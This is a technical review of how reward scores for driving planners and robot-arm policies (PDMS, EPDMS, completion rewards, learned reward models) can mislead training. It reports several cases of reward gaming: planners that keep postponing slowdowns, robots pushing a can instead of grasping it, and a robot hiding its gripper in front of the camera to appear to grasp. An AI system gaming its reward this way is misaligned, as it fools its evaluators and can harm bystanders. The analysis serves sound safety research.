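The loss in driving direction occurs because the formula gives direction no weight. To test this, Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans on navhard, a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes. Both plans in a pair had the same speed profile, but one shifted sideways into oncoming lanes and travelled 8.8 m the wrong way on average. The average difference in PDMS was 0.002 points out of 100. When they multiplied the score by a direction term, as the formula already does with NC, the wrong-way plans lost about 80 points.

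Comfort has a weight, but its limits are so loose that they rarely affect the score. Plans failed the comfort test in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations. The limit for braking is about 4 metres per second squared, and milder braking gets no extra credit. Plans never fail because of sideways acceleration, since the simulated car's model always outputs zero for it. In 274 of 450 navhard scenes, several of DiffusionDrive 2's 800 candidate plans tied for the highest PDMS. Within each tied group, the peak sideways acceleration the plans required ranged, on average, from about 1 to 6 metres per second squared.

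The controller that makes the simulated car follow each plan also smooths it, so the score misses much of the plan's roughness. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in the smaller ReCogDrive's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Smoothing DiffusionDrive 2's waypoints removed at least 70% of the heading jitter on two test sets and changed average PDMS by less than one point. If a real car's controller smooths plans equally well, its passengers may not feel the jitter.

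### Changing how the car follows its plan

That defence depends on the controller, so Zhu and colleagues tested the planner with and without it. They used 288 scenes from a set on which an earlier planner had often failed. In each scene, the planner being tested replanned every half second for four seconds, using new camera images rendered from the car's current position. The usual controller followed each plan in one condition, while in the other, called playback, the car moved exactly as planned. The table gives average PDMS before and after reinforcement learning.

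| Planner | With the controller | With playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2B | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive, 8B | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

Training improved all four planners with the controller but made three of them much worse with playback. Qwen-Drive left the road in 26 scenes before reinforcement learning and in 111 afterwards.

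Qwen-Drive's successive plans help explain how this happened. In an earlier playback run of 287 scenes, 83% of the trained planner's plans included a slowdown between half a second and one second ahead. But the car carried out only the first half second before the planner replaced the plan, and the new plan usually set a higher speed for the moment when the old one had set a lower one. In 196 scenes, this happened at all seven replans, so the planner kept postponing the slowdown. The planner trained only by imitation did this in one scene. When the researchers kept the first plan for all four seconds, switching to playback lowered the score by only about half a point.

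No real car follows a plan perfectly, so playback is not more realistic than the controller. The experiment doesn't identify which feature of the plans caused the collapse. It does show that the benefit of training on PDMS can depend on simulation software unrelated to what passengers or pedestrians want. Staying close to human driving did not reliably prevent the collapse, since Qwen-Drive had the recorded drive in its reward and still lost the most.

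### NAVSIM v2 and drivers who break the rules

The second version of NAVSIM fills some of the gaps with an extended score, EPDMS:

$$\mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \mathrm{DDC} \times \mathrm{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{LK} + 2\,\mathrm{HC} + 2\,\mathrm{EC}}{16}.$$

DDC covers driving direction and TLC covers obeying traffic lights. Breaking either rule can now reduce the whole score to zero. LK is lane keeping. HC, history comfort, applies the comfort limits to the car's recent as well as future movement. EC, extended comfort, checks whether two successive plans produce similar motion.

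These additions removed most of the apparent improvement on navhard's official test, which scores planners in the original scenes and in synthetic variations of them. The scores of the two ReCogDrive models and Qwen-Drive each changed by less than one point after reinforcement learning, and all three changes could be due to chance. These three models left the road less often and made more progress, but their extended comfort scores in the original scenes fell from 76–82 to 20–35. NoRD's overall score still rose, from 17.8 to 25.7. All these planners had trained on rewards based on the first version's terms, so the results don't show what training on EPDMS would do.

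Human drivers sometimes score badly too. Lian and colleagues collected the navtest scenes in which the human's PDMS was below 85. These drivers averaged 82.3, with no collisions and no road departures. Their progress score was only 60.1, which accounts for 16.6 of the 17.7 points they lost. A driver who does everything else perfectly still scores below 85 if progress is below 64.

Lian and colleagues treat this driving as suboptimal. Some of these drivers may have been needlessly slow, but others may have slowed down for a child near the kerb. If the child then stays on the kerb, the recording contains nothing for a faster plan to hit, so PDMS rewards driving past at full speed, even though many parents would prefer the slower car. A low score in these scenes is therefore weak evidence that the driver did anything wrong.

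The researchers also collected scenes in which the human's EPDMS was below 80, and some of these drivers were clearly at fault. One in Singapore drove on the wrong side of the road, and one in Las Vegas turned left against a traffic light. But the group's lowest score was for lane keeping, at 46.2. A car fails that test if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for two seconds outside an intersection. A driver could easily fail it by giving a cyclist extra room. Across all of navtest, the human drivers' average for lane keeping is 87.4, so about one recorded drive in eight fails. A failure rate that high suggests the rule is too strict.

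NAVSIM v2 handles such cases with a human filter. If the recorded driver scores zero on a rule, a planner is not penalised for breaking that rule in the same scene. A planner that gives the cyclist room therefore avoids a penalty, but so does one that copies the illegal left turn in Las Vegas. The turn could even score higher than waiting because it makes more progress. The filter gives the right result only when the driver was right to break the rule, but removing it would penalise planners even for justified violations.

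Someone has to look at the scene to decide which was right, as Waymo's raters did for the Rater Feedback Score. The overall average also reveals little about scores in individual hard scenes. On navhard, the human drivers averaged 89.9 and DiffusionDrive 2 averaged 73.3. Yet in one difficult scene that Zhu and colleagues illustrate, a visibly wobbling plan from DiffusionDrive 2 scored 97.9, while the human scored 87.8.

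### What eight planners can show

Despite these faults, one could still argue that planners with higher PDMS drive better. The best evidence comes from *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026), which collects published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive runs a planner through 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, where other traffic reacts to the car.

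| Planner | PDMS | Bench2Drive Driving Score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.81 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 59.95 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.71 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.86 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.15 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.77 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.15 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.02 |

The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.90. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36, which is not statistically significant, between the Driving Score and distance from the recorded path, the kind of error that ADE measures. Recalculating it from the values in their table gives −0.14. Their comparison used seven planners, only three of them among the eight, and a version of the Driving Score that penalises slow driving more heavily. It can't rule out a moderate relationship, but it gives no reason to prefer ADE.

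PDMS and the Driving Score are probably related, but eight planners are too few to measure the correlation precisely. A standard approximation puts its 95% confidence interval at roughly 0.55 to 0.98. Much of the correlation comes from the weakest planners, and it falls to 0.60 among the five with the highest PDMS. Adding DriveDPO as a ninth planner, with its PDMS of 90.0 and published Driving Score of 62.02, would lower the overall correlation to 0.85, if both results come from the same version of the model. The Driving Score can also vary by about 5 points between runs of the same planner, which is enough to change the order of some neighbouring planners in the table.

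The study also found that progress predicted the Driving Score better than any other part of PDMS, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation for avoiding at-fault collisions was only 0.45, partly because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. These results offer some support for giving progress a large weight. SafeDrive had the best results on collisions, road departures and time to collision, but it came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the scoring protocol behind these eight results reports slow driving separately, so their explanation is doubtful.

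A correlation across different planners also doesn't show that training one planner to score higher makes it drive better. The eight planners differ in their sensors, image networks and training data, and one that detects the road more accurately should do better on both tests. The before-and-after comparisons are more relevant to training. In those comparisons, a higher PDMS came with better closed-loop driving for all four planners when the simulation kept the usual controller, but only for NoRD when it used playback.

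The Driving Score is also hand-written. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5. A car that hits a pedestrian and finishes the route therefore gets 50 points, the same as a car that stops halfway without harming anyone.

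## Rewarding task completion alone in manipulation

The driving scores subtract points for a collision, but engineers who fine-tune VLAs for robot arms often use a simpler reward, which is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it doesn't.

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) uses this reward to train OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA. The policy attempts each simulated scene several times, and the simulator scores each attempt 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely, using the same group advantage as the planners trained on PDMS.

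Completion reward takes little human effort because nobody has to rate rollouts or design a separate score for each task. It is also easy to check and hard to fake. A reward model that scores camera images may classify a hidden mug as being in the sink, but a simulator has the mug's coordinates. For the same reasons, researchers use completion reward as a control condition when they test learned rewards.

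Rewarding task completion alone works well. After imitating one demonstration per task, the policy completed 48.9% of LIBERO trials, and reinforcement learning raised this to 96.9%. Imitating 50 demonstrations per task gave 91.0%. On real robot arms, reinforcement learning raised the success rate of a policy trained entirely in simulation from 17.5% to 38.5% across four tasks. The method fails if the starting policy never succeeds, because every attempt then earns a reward of 0.

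### Two rollouts with the same reward

Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a shelf, and a wine glass stands near the direct path. In three of eight attempts, the arm goes around the glass and finishes. In another three, it knocks the glass over and finishes. In the last two, it creeps past the glass and runs out of time. With a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every finished attempt gets an advantage of about +0.58, whether or not the glass fell, and the two slow attempts get −1.73. Training therefore makes knocking over the glass more likely and creeping past it less likely.

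Li and colleagues exclude groups of attempts that all earn the same reward from training. If the reward depends only on task completion, a robot that always finished the task but broke the glass every time would never learn to stop breaking it.

When only task completion is rewarded, training can even favour knocking a glass over. If the direct path, which hits the glass, succeeds 95% of the time and the detour around it succeeds 85% of the time, the direct path gets a higher average reward.

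A KL penalty would limit this effect. Under the closed-form solution, two outcomes with equal rewards keep the ratio of their starting probabilities, so a policy that usually avoided the glass would still usually avoid it. Li and colleagues removed the penalty to save memory and let the policy explore more widely. Without it, the objective does not preserve the demonstrators' way of doing the task.

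Some newer methods reward progress at each step, as *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. This gives the policy more frequent feedback, but a reward for progress alone still does not penalize the robot for breaking a glass.

### Pushing where the demonstrators grasped

In one of Li and colleagues' simulated tasks, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration shows the arm grasping the can, carrying it and setting it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push when the task was to place one object to the left or right of another. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut, and say it arises because grasping and pushing earn the same reward.

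They present pushcut as a discovery, and sometimes it would be one. If the can is sealed, the table is smooth and the path is clear, pushing is quicker and the arm can't drop the can. A user who cares only about where the can ends up would be happy with it, and a robot trained by imitation alone would have been unlikely to find it. The success rate on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, although pushing may not explain the whole gain.

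The same user would object to pushing the can if it were open and full, or if its base scratched the table. If the simulator models neither spills nor scratches, training would not favor grasping in those cases. Li and colleagues tested other tasks on real robots, so their results don't show how pushing the can would work on a real table.

Pushing is reward hacking only when it makes the result worse for the people whose preferences the reward is meant to represent. Requiring the robot to grasp the can would prevent the spill, but it would also forbid pushing where pushing is better. Knox and colleagues identified this problem with reward shaping in their work on driving. A penalty for spills and scratches would leave the robot free to push or grasp.

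### How often successful robots do something unsafe

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu et al., 2026) checks each rollout of existing simulated tasks for problems that completion scores miss, such as a contact force above 200 newtons, a bystander object moved more than 5 mm, or a carried object tilted more than 15 degrees. It leaves the tasks unchanged and omits checks that conflict with them, such as the tilt limit when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

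Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of the LIBERO tasks, yet 18–28% of their rollouts were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, a set of kitchen tasks, 38–56% of each policy's successful rollouts broke at least one limit. Completing more tasks did not make policies safer. One policy completed 43.1% of the kitchen tasks and 52.0% of its rollouts were safe, while another completed 81.9% and 50.1% of its rollouts were safe.

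These results don't show that reinforcement learning makes robots less careful. Two of the LIBERO policies had been trained with it, and their unsafe shares of 23.6% and 21.8% fall within the range for policies trained only by imitation. Fan and colleagues did not compare either policy with its version from before reinforcement learning. Training for completion could improve safety, since 58% of failed rollouts broke a limit, compared with 22% of successful ones.

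The exact rates depend on where the limits are set. Few people would mind a robot nudging a salt shaker by 6 mm. In one kitchen task, every successful rollout by every policy broke a limit, so the task may require contact that the checks forbid. Simulated contact forces can also be inaccurate, but in a small test on a real arm, 4 of 26 successful rollouts were unsafe.

Fan and colleagues then used their checks to train π0.5. They made 607 pairs of successful rollouts, each with one safe and one unsafe rollout from the same starting scene, and fine-tuned the policy on them with DPO. Averaged over three training runs, the share of safe rollouts rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The policy could not have learned to prefer the safe rollouts from a completion reward, which is 1 for both rollouts in every pair.

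### The LIBERO-Safety benchmark

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds new tasks around hazards instead of checking old ones. The robot must not touch certain objects, and its gripper must not press on delicate ones with more than a set force. In one task, neither the robot nor a bowl may touch a perfume bottle, and there is a limit on the gripper's force on a simulated human hand.

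The benchmark has 75 tasks in five groups, each with three levels of difficulty. Four groups test movement: grasping objects in the right place, working with a person, avoiding clutter on a table, and avoiding a hand that holds an object. The fifth involves no robot movement and tests whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. One model refused 80% of openly harmful instructions but only 20% of those with a hidden danger.

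Any violation ends the episode as a failure, so the success rate counts only rollouts that finish without a violation. Cui and colleagues report the collision rate separately. They fine-tuned eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, in which a motion planner produced most of the movements. The table gives success rates at the hardest level, which the demonstrations did not cover.

| Model | Grasping | Working with a person | Avoiding clutter | Avoiding a hand |
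|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 4.0% | 0.7% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.3% | 68.7% | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| π0 | 11.3% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| π0.5 | 35.3% | 83.3% | 56.7% | 51.3% |
| UniVLA | 10.7% | 22.0% | 34.7% | 19.3% |
| VLA-JEPA | 16.7% | 59.3% | 49.3% | 46.7% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 13.3% | 68.0% | 48.0% | 49.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 19.3% | 73.3% | 52.7% | 50.0% |

A robot can score low here without being dangerous. When π0.5 had to avoid a hand, it collided in 10.0% of trials and succeeded in 51.3%, so almost 39% of trials ended without a collision or a success. Cui and colleagues found that arms often halted, wavered until time ran out, got stuck in awkward positions or picked up the wrong object. A planner with full knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87.0% of trials and never collided.

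A robot's success rate can also stay almost the same while its safety gets worse. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects in the easiest clutter tasks, π0.5's success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%.

A related benchmark, SafeLIBERO, still counts a task as complete if the robot hits something on the way. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) reports that π0.5 completed one task in 84% of trials but avoided collisions in only 42%. In at least 42% of trials, therefore, the robot must have completed the task and also hit something.

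LIBERO-Safety's success rate would be a better training reward than completion alone, since knocking over the glass would earn 0. But timing out harmlessly would also earn 0. A robot that finishes 80% of the time and hits somebody's hand the other 20% would score higher than one that finishes 70% of the time and otherwise stops safely. To rank the second robot higher, the objective has to treat harm as worse than an ordinary failure. (Researchers have also used LIBERO-Safety to test run-time selection, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged.)

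### Adding safety to the score

In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train for different aims. They ranked OpenVLA's rollouts by a weighted sum of three terms: whether the robot finished the task, how probable the rollout was under the policy, and how well the rollout met a chosen aim. For the third term, a language model wrote cost functions for each stage of the task. They then paired high-ranked rollouts with low-ranked ones and trained the policy on these pairs with a form of DPO.

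GRAPE reports that its method raised success by 51.79% on familiar tasks. Aligning the policy for safety reduced collisions by 37.44%, and aligning it for efficiency shortened rollouts by 11.15%. The same method could therefore produce different behaviour when engineers changed the alignment goal.

The formula limits how much safety can count, however. The third term is its weight times $e^{-C}$, where $C$ is the total cost. This factor is 1 when the cost is zero, 0.007 at a cost of 5, and practically zero at a cost of 10. Severe accidents therefore get nearly the same score as moderate ones. If finishing has a larger weight than this term, a rollout that finishes after a severe accident can outrank one that stops safely, provided the policy was about equally likely to produce both.

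GRAPE sets the balance between aims during training, while *MO-VLA* (Yang, Wu and Jing, 2026) lets the user change it at run time. A language model turns "open the drawer carefully" into the instruction "open the drawer" and two weights, such as 0.3 for efficiency and 0.7 for safety. The weights adjust the signals inside the part of the network that chooses actions. The policy is trained with many different weights, so a single policy can serve users who want different things.

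In simulation, MO-VLA's behaviour shifted steadily from efficient to "safe" as the request changed from "rapidly" to "precisely". Its average success rate over eight tasks was 90%, compared with 88% for a similar model trained on the ordinary task reward. But "safety" in these experiments means smooth, low-energy movement, so an arm that gently pushed a glass off the table could still score well.

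### A price or a limit

With a weighted sum, enough success can make up for any amount of harm. A constraint instead sets a limit on harm and looks for the most successful policy within it. If $R$ is the completion reward and $C$ is 1 when the glass falls, the two objectives are

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[C] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[R]\ \text{ subject to }\ \mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

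Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for a fallen glass and $d$ is the highest acceptable probability that a glass falls. This invented example compares three ways of moving the mug in two kitchens, with $\lambda = 1$.

| Route | Glass falls | Finishes, kitchen 1 | Score, kitchen 1 | Finishes, kitchen 2 | Score, kitchen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past the glass | 10% | 96% | 0.86 | 96% | 0.86 |
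| Round the glass | 2% | 90% | 0.88 | 70% | 0.68 |
| Wide detour | 0% | 70% | 0.70 | 60% | 0.60 |

In the first kitchen, the weighted sum and a constraint with a 2% limit both favour going round the glass. Under the constraint, the direct route breaks the limit, and the robot finishes less often on the wide detour. In the second kitchen, the routes that avoid the glass are harder, so the weighted sum favours the direct route and the glass falls five times as often. The constraint still favours going round the glass, but the robot finishes less often.

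A different penalty for letting the glass fall would give the same answer as the constraint. In the first kitchen, any penalty between 0.75 and 10 works, but in the second it has to be between 3.25 and 5. Engineers who use a weighted sum would have to find a suitable penalty for each kitchen, or one that works in all of them. Training with a constraint commonly adjusts the penalty automatically, raising it when the glass falls more often than the constraint allows and lowering it when the glass falls less often.

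The constraint is better than a weighted sum for protecting a bystander who never agreed to trade their safety for the user's time. But it can make a robot useless if no route within the limit completes the task. A weighted sum suits harms that people would trade for speed, such as a little extra noise.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) explains that SafeVLA, a training method from 2025, maximises task reward while keeping each kind of safety cost within a limit. These limits apply to averages, so they don't rule out individual accidents. If the limit allowed accidents on 2% of moves, a robot that moves ten mugs a day past a glass could knock the glass over once every five days. *VLSA* (2025) argues that safety learned through reinforcement learning remains a soft objective, and adds explicit constraints on the robot's movements at run time.

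*ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that adjusting the penalty for safety violations during training often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its method uses camera images to estimate whether the robot is in a safe region. The policy learns to complete the task inside that region and to return to safety near the edge. Across five benchmarks, its total safety cost was 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 0.13 higher.

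Both kinds of objective cover only harms that somebody measures. A simulator can record that a glass fell, but a robot in a home usually has to infer this from camera images. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video model to predict collisions, while *ShieldVLA* trains its safety estimate on scores a vision-language model gives to images. If those scores miss a kind of damage that people care about, the robot can stay within its limit and still cause that damage.

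## Learned reward models compared with human evaluators: the RoboArena test

Writing a reward by hand takes expert effort for every new task, and some results, such as a small tear in a folded napkin, are hard to capture in a formula. Developers therefore increasingly use embodied reward models, which take an instruction and a video of a robot and return a score for each frame. The same model can score many different tasks. Developers use the scores to train policies, to choose actions at run time, or to grade rollouts in place of people.

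In *Position*, Tian and colleagues compared three learned reward models with human evaluators. The models' judgments usually matched the evaluators' on simple tasks, but were little better than guessing on the hardest ones.

### How the three models score a video

ReWiND learns from successful demonstrations. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, label frame $t$ of a video with $T$ frames as $t/T$, so the middle frame counts as 50% complete and the last as 100%. They also pair each instruction $c$ with a video of some other task, and label every frame of that video zero. Training minimises

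$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(R(o_{1:t};c)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t};c)^2.$$

Because demonstrations contain few failures, Zhang and colleagues create artificial ones by playing part of a video backwards. For example, a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup might play forward to frame 6 and then back to frame 3. The labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.3, and the clip looks roughly as if the robot had grasped the cup and dropped it.

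Dopamine is a vision-language model that compares two moments. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, had people mark the frames that separate the steps of each expert demonstration. Every step gets an equal share of the progress $\Phi$, which runs from 0 to 1. The model learns to predict the "hop" from one moment $p$ to another moment $q$:

$$H = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\Phi_q-\Phi_p}{1-\Phi_p} & \text{if } q \text{ comes later in the demonstration,}\\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi_q-\Phi_p}{\Phi_p} & \text{if } q \text{ comes earlier.}\end{cases}$$

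Going from 50% to 75% is a hop of 0.5, since it covers half of what remained, while dropping from 50% to 25% is a hop of −0.5. The training set has 35 million such examples from about 3,400 hours of video.

GVL needs no robot training. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) ask a general vision-language model to estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each frame. When the frames were in order, the model tended to give steadily rising percentages regardless of how well the robot had done, so GVL shuffles the frames.

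### Why the labels reward the appearance of progress

In a successful demonstration, the task gets closer to completion as time passes, so a frame's position in the video is an easy-to-obtain label for progress. But this label doesn't distinguish progress from other things that change along with it. Suppose every training video shows a robot carrying a lid from a bowl to the table without touching anything. One reward model scores how far the lid has travelled. Another does the same, but drops to zero if the lid knocks the bowl. Both have the same training loss because the lid never knocks the bowl in the videos. This is the same underdetermination as in the dirty blue mugs example. If a demonstrator did knock the bowl and carried on, the labels would keep rising and training would favour the first model.

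Playing videos backwards doesn't supply the missing examples of collisions and spills. It shows the lid returning to the bowl, or poured nuts flying back into the cup. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a later model whose labels rest on a similar assumption, giving the top score of 5 to every demonstration from Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot recordings.

The usual test of these models doesn't detect the problem either. Value-order correlation, which Ma and colleagues introduced, measures whether a model's scores put the frames of an expert video in the right order. Dopamine scored 0.953 out of 1 in its developers' tests, but a model that tracked only elapsed time would score 1.

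### The test against human scores

Tian and colleagues needed rollouts that included failures and that people had graded. They found them in RoboArena, a network for comparing robot policies. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how evaluators at seven academic institutions ran policies on the same type of robot arm. A server assigned an evaluator two policies without naming them. The evaluator then arranged the objects, chose a task, and ran both policies from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator scored each rollout from 0 to 100 for the most progress it made, chose the better one, and wrote down why. The first round had 612 of these comparisons. Evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts.

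Tian and colleagues used 723 RoboArena tasks with two to six rollouts each. They sorted the tasks into seven types, in what they considered increasing order of complexity: picking and placing, pushing or pulling, opening or closing, stacking, reorienting, pouring, and using a tool. Picking and placing has 427 tasks, and each of the other types has 30 to 72.

For each rollout, they added up a model's scores over all the frames. For every pair of rollouts of the same task with different human scores, they then checked whether the model's totals put the pair in the same order as the human scores. If people scored three rollouts 100, 60 and 60, there are two pairs to check. A model whose totals are 9, 11 and 7 gets one of them right, for an accuracy of 0.5, the same as the average for random guessing.

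The three models' accuracy was 0.72 to 0.77 for picking and placing, so even the best one ranked almost a quarter of the pairs in the opposite order from human evaluators. Accuracy fell to the low or middle 0.6s for reorienting and pouring, and to between 0.52 and 0.62 for using a tool.

The overall decline is probably real, but the differences between neighbouring task types may not be. There were only 47 tool-use tasks. If each supplied one independent comparison, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, though extra pairs per task would narrow it. Dopamine might also have done better if Tian and colleagues had adapted it to each new task with one demonstration, as Tan and colleagues do.

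Adding up frame scores could also have caused some of the errors. A robot that finishes the task in ten frames, with scores rising evenly to 1, totals 5.5, while one that gets halfway in ten frames and waits there for another ten totals 7.75. GVL normally takes the same number of frames from every video, which avoids this problem, but Tian and colleagues mention no such correction for the other two models.

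In another respect, the test may have been too easy. Atreya and colleagues report that evaluators regularly gave two rollouts equal scores but still preferred one, for example because the robot moved faster or more confidently. The accuracy measure leaves out those pairs, so it mostly tests whether a model can recognise progress. The models might agree with people even less about how a robot should do a task.

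### The lid and the nuts

Two videos show the models' failures more directly. In one, which Tian and colleagues recorded on their own robot, the instruction is to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting the bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models' scores keep rising, even though the instruction stated this preference. In the other, the RoboArena video of the spilled nuts, the scores from two models, GVL and ReWiND, keep rising.

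Tian and colleagues conclude that the models systematically over-reward bad behaviour. The accuracy figures alone can't establish this, since a model that scored good rollouts too low would also put pairs in the wrong order. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) provides better evidence. Its 13 models were asked whether 2,197 manipulation attempts had succeeded, and they showed a consistent bias towards answering "success" when the images were ambiguous. The best model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 0.77. A policy trained on scores with this bias can learn to produce failures that are scored as successes.

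### Showing a model what failure looks like

Tian and colleagues argue that developers need data on bad robot behaviour. They tested this only on GVL, because they could add examples to its prompt without retraining it. Their version used GPT-5 with a prompt that already asked for low scores for undesired or unsafe actions.

They tried three kinds of example. A language model first summarised the evaluators' written comments on each task into descriptions of typical failures, such as grasping the right object but not letting go. These descriptions hardly improved accuracy, but adding images from videos of real failures raised it by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where a failure is usually easy to see.

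For pouring and tool use, the model also needed a score for each frame of the failed rollout. RoboArena has only one score per rollout, so Tian and colleagues had GVL score a pair of rollouts ten times. They kept a set of scores whose totals matched the human preference and used the worse rollout and its scores as the example. This raised accuracy by about 10% on the hardest tasks. In one video, the model now lowered its score sharply when the robot dropped a whiteboard wiper.

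Even if the gain was 10 percentage points, accuracy on tool use would have reached at most about 0.72, the bottom of the original range for picking and placing. The examples also came from the same task that GVL was scoring, and a robot starting a new job in a new home would have no such examples. The experiment doesn't show whether failures from other tasks would help, or what happens when developers train a model on failures.

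Several research groups have trained reward models on failed robot attempts. RoboReward's training data include failed rollouts from RoboArena, and *Robometer*'s (2026) include RoboArena comparisons and thousands of other failures. *DenseReward* (2026) disturbs a simulated robot while it works to cause physical failures, and labels the reward throughout.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. When they ranked the videos by either Robometer's or RoboReward's final score, the top tenth contained about twice as many fully completed tasks as a random tenth would. Both models were much worse at tracking progress during a task. RoboReward's score stayed the same at about three quarters of the moments when the robot made or lost progress, and Robometer detected only 26% of the losses.

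In FailBench, five specialised detectors did worse than the pretrained models they were built from. This is some evidence against the view that more failure data will help. One possible reason is that developers often construct training failures, for example by editing successful recordings, and a detector can learn to recognise traces of the editing. Tian and colleagues ask mainly for real failures, and suggest that companies and laboratories keep and share those that happen in routine operation.

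### Other explanations for the disagreement

Vision-language models have seen many accidents and failures in their web data, so a lack of bad examples might not be the problem. Tian and colleagues reply that few of those examples show robots or come with a human judgement of the behaviour. GPT-5's failure to penalise the lid and the small effect of written descriptions both support them. But models seem to learn more from web data than this reply suggests. In FailBench, every general-purpose model except the smallest beat every specialised failure detector. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol was better at detecting lost progress than any specialised model, but it still performed poorly. When it compared pairs of frames, it caught 36% of the losses, and only a third of those it reported were real.

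The models might also be missing information from touch, force and sound. Tian and colleagues answer that people can judge the rollouts without feeling any forces. This is convincing for the lid, because anyone watching the video can see it hit the bowl. But RoboArena's evaluators ran the robots themselves and could presumably hear a collision or look from another angle, so the argument is less convincing for RoboArena in general.

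People make mistakes too when they have only one view. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot trained on people's choices between pairs of video clips. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but instead put its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines that helped the evaluators judge depth. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) reports that a visual judge with a fixed camera made a similar error, accepting some attempts in which the object was still hovering over a tray.

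Better camera views may do more than force data to reveal failed attempts. No model in FailBench scored above 0.60 on contact-dependent assembly tasks, but *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) shows that images can reveal failures of this kind. Bedi simulated a robot inserting a peg and kept only the attempts that the robot's own check had counted as successes. A detector that used the final image caught 94% of the hidden failures. One that used joint movements caught 65%, and adding force data to it made no measurable difference. The simulation was simple and had no sensor noise, but Liang and colleagues also found, using real robots, that extra cameras improved all five models that could take each view separately.

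Another proposal is to keep the same data and have the model estimate its own uncertainty. Tian and colleagues correctly object that successes alone can't calibrate the false-positive rate. That rate is the share of bad rollouts that a model scores as good, so measuring it requires bad rollouts. Calibrating on good rollouts controls only how often the model mistakenly rejects them.

Uncertainty estimates can be useful even when they are uncalibrated. Dopamine has an optional check that estimates progress both from the starting image and from the goal image. If the two estimates differ widely, such as 80% and 30%, the scene is probably unfamiliar, and the check keeps the score from changing much. But the check would miss a failure that looks familiar. When the lid is three quarters of the way to the table, both estimates may be about 75%, whether or not the lid hit the bowl.

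Engineers could also replace the learned score with rules that software can verify. They could write these in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how measured quantities must behave over time. A rule could require the lid to stay at least one centimetre from the bowl from the end of the lift until the lid reaches the table. A collision would break the rule, however much progress the robot had made. Tian and colleagues object that such rules have been hard to extend to the variety of the real world, and suggest combining them with learned rewards. This seems sensible, because the rule would protect the bowl even if the learned score did not. But it works only if software can locate the lid and the bowl in the images, and if somebody anticipated the collision. It would be much harder to write a rule for the confident movement that some RoboArena evaluators preferred.

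## Training against a learned reward: the robot that opens the wrong drawer

When engineers train a policy on a reward model's scores, the policy shifts towards whatever the model scores highly, including behavior it scores highly by mistake. If they only use the model to grade finished rollouts, its mistakes produce wrong grades but don't change the policy. The reward models in the RoboArena test often disagreed with people, but this doesn't show how well training on them would work, because a policy can improve a great deal on an imperfect reward.

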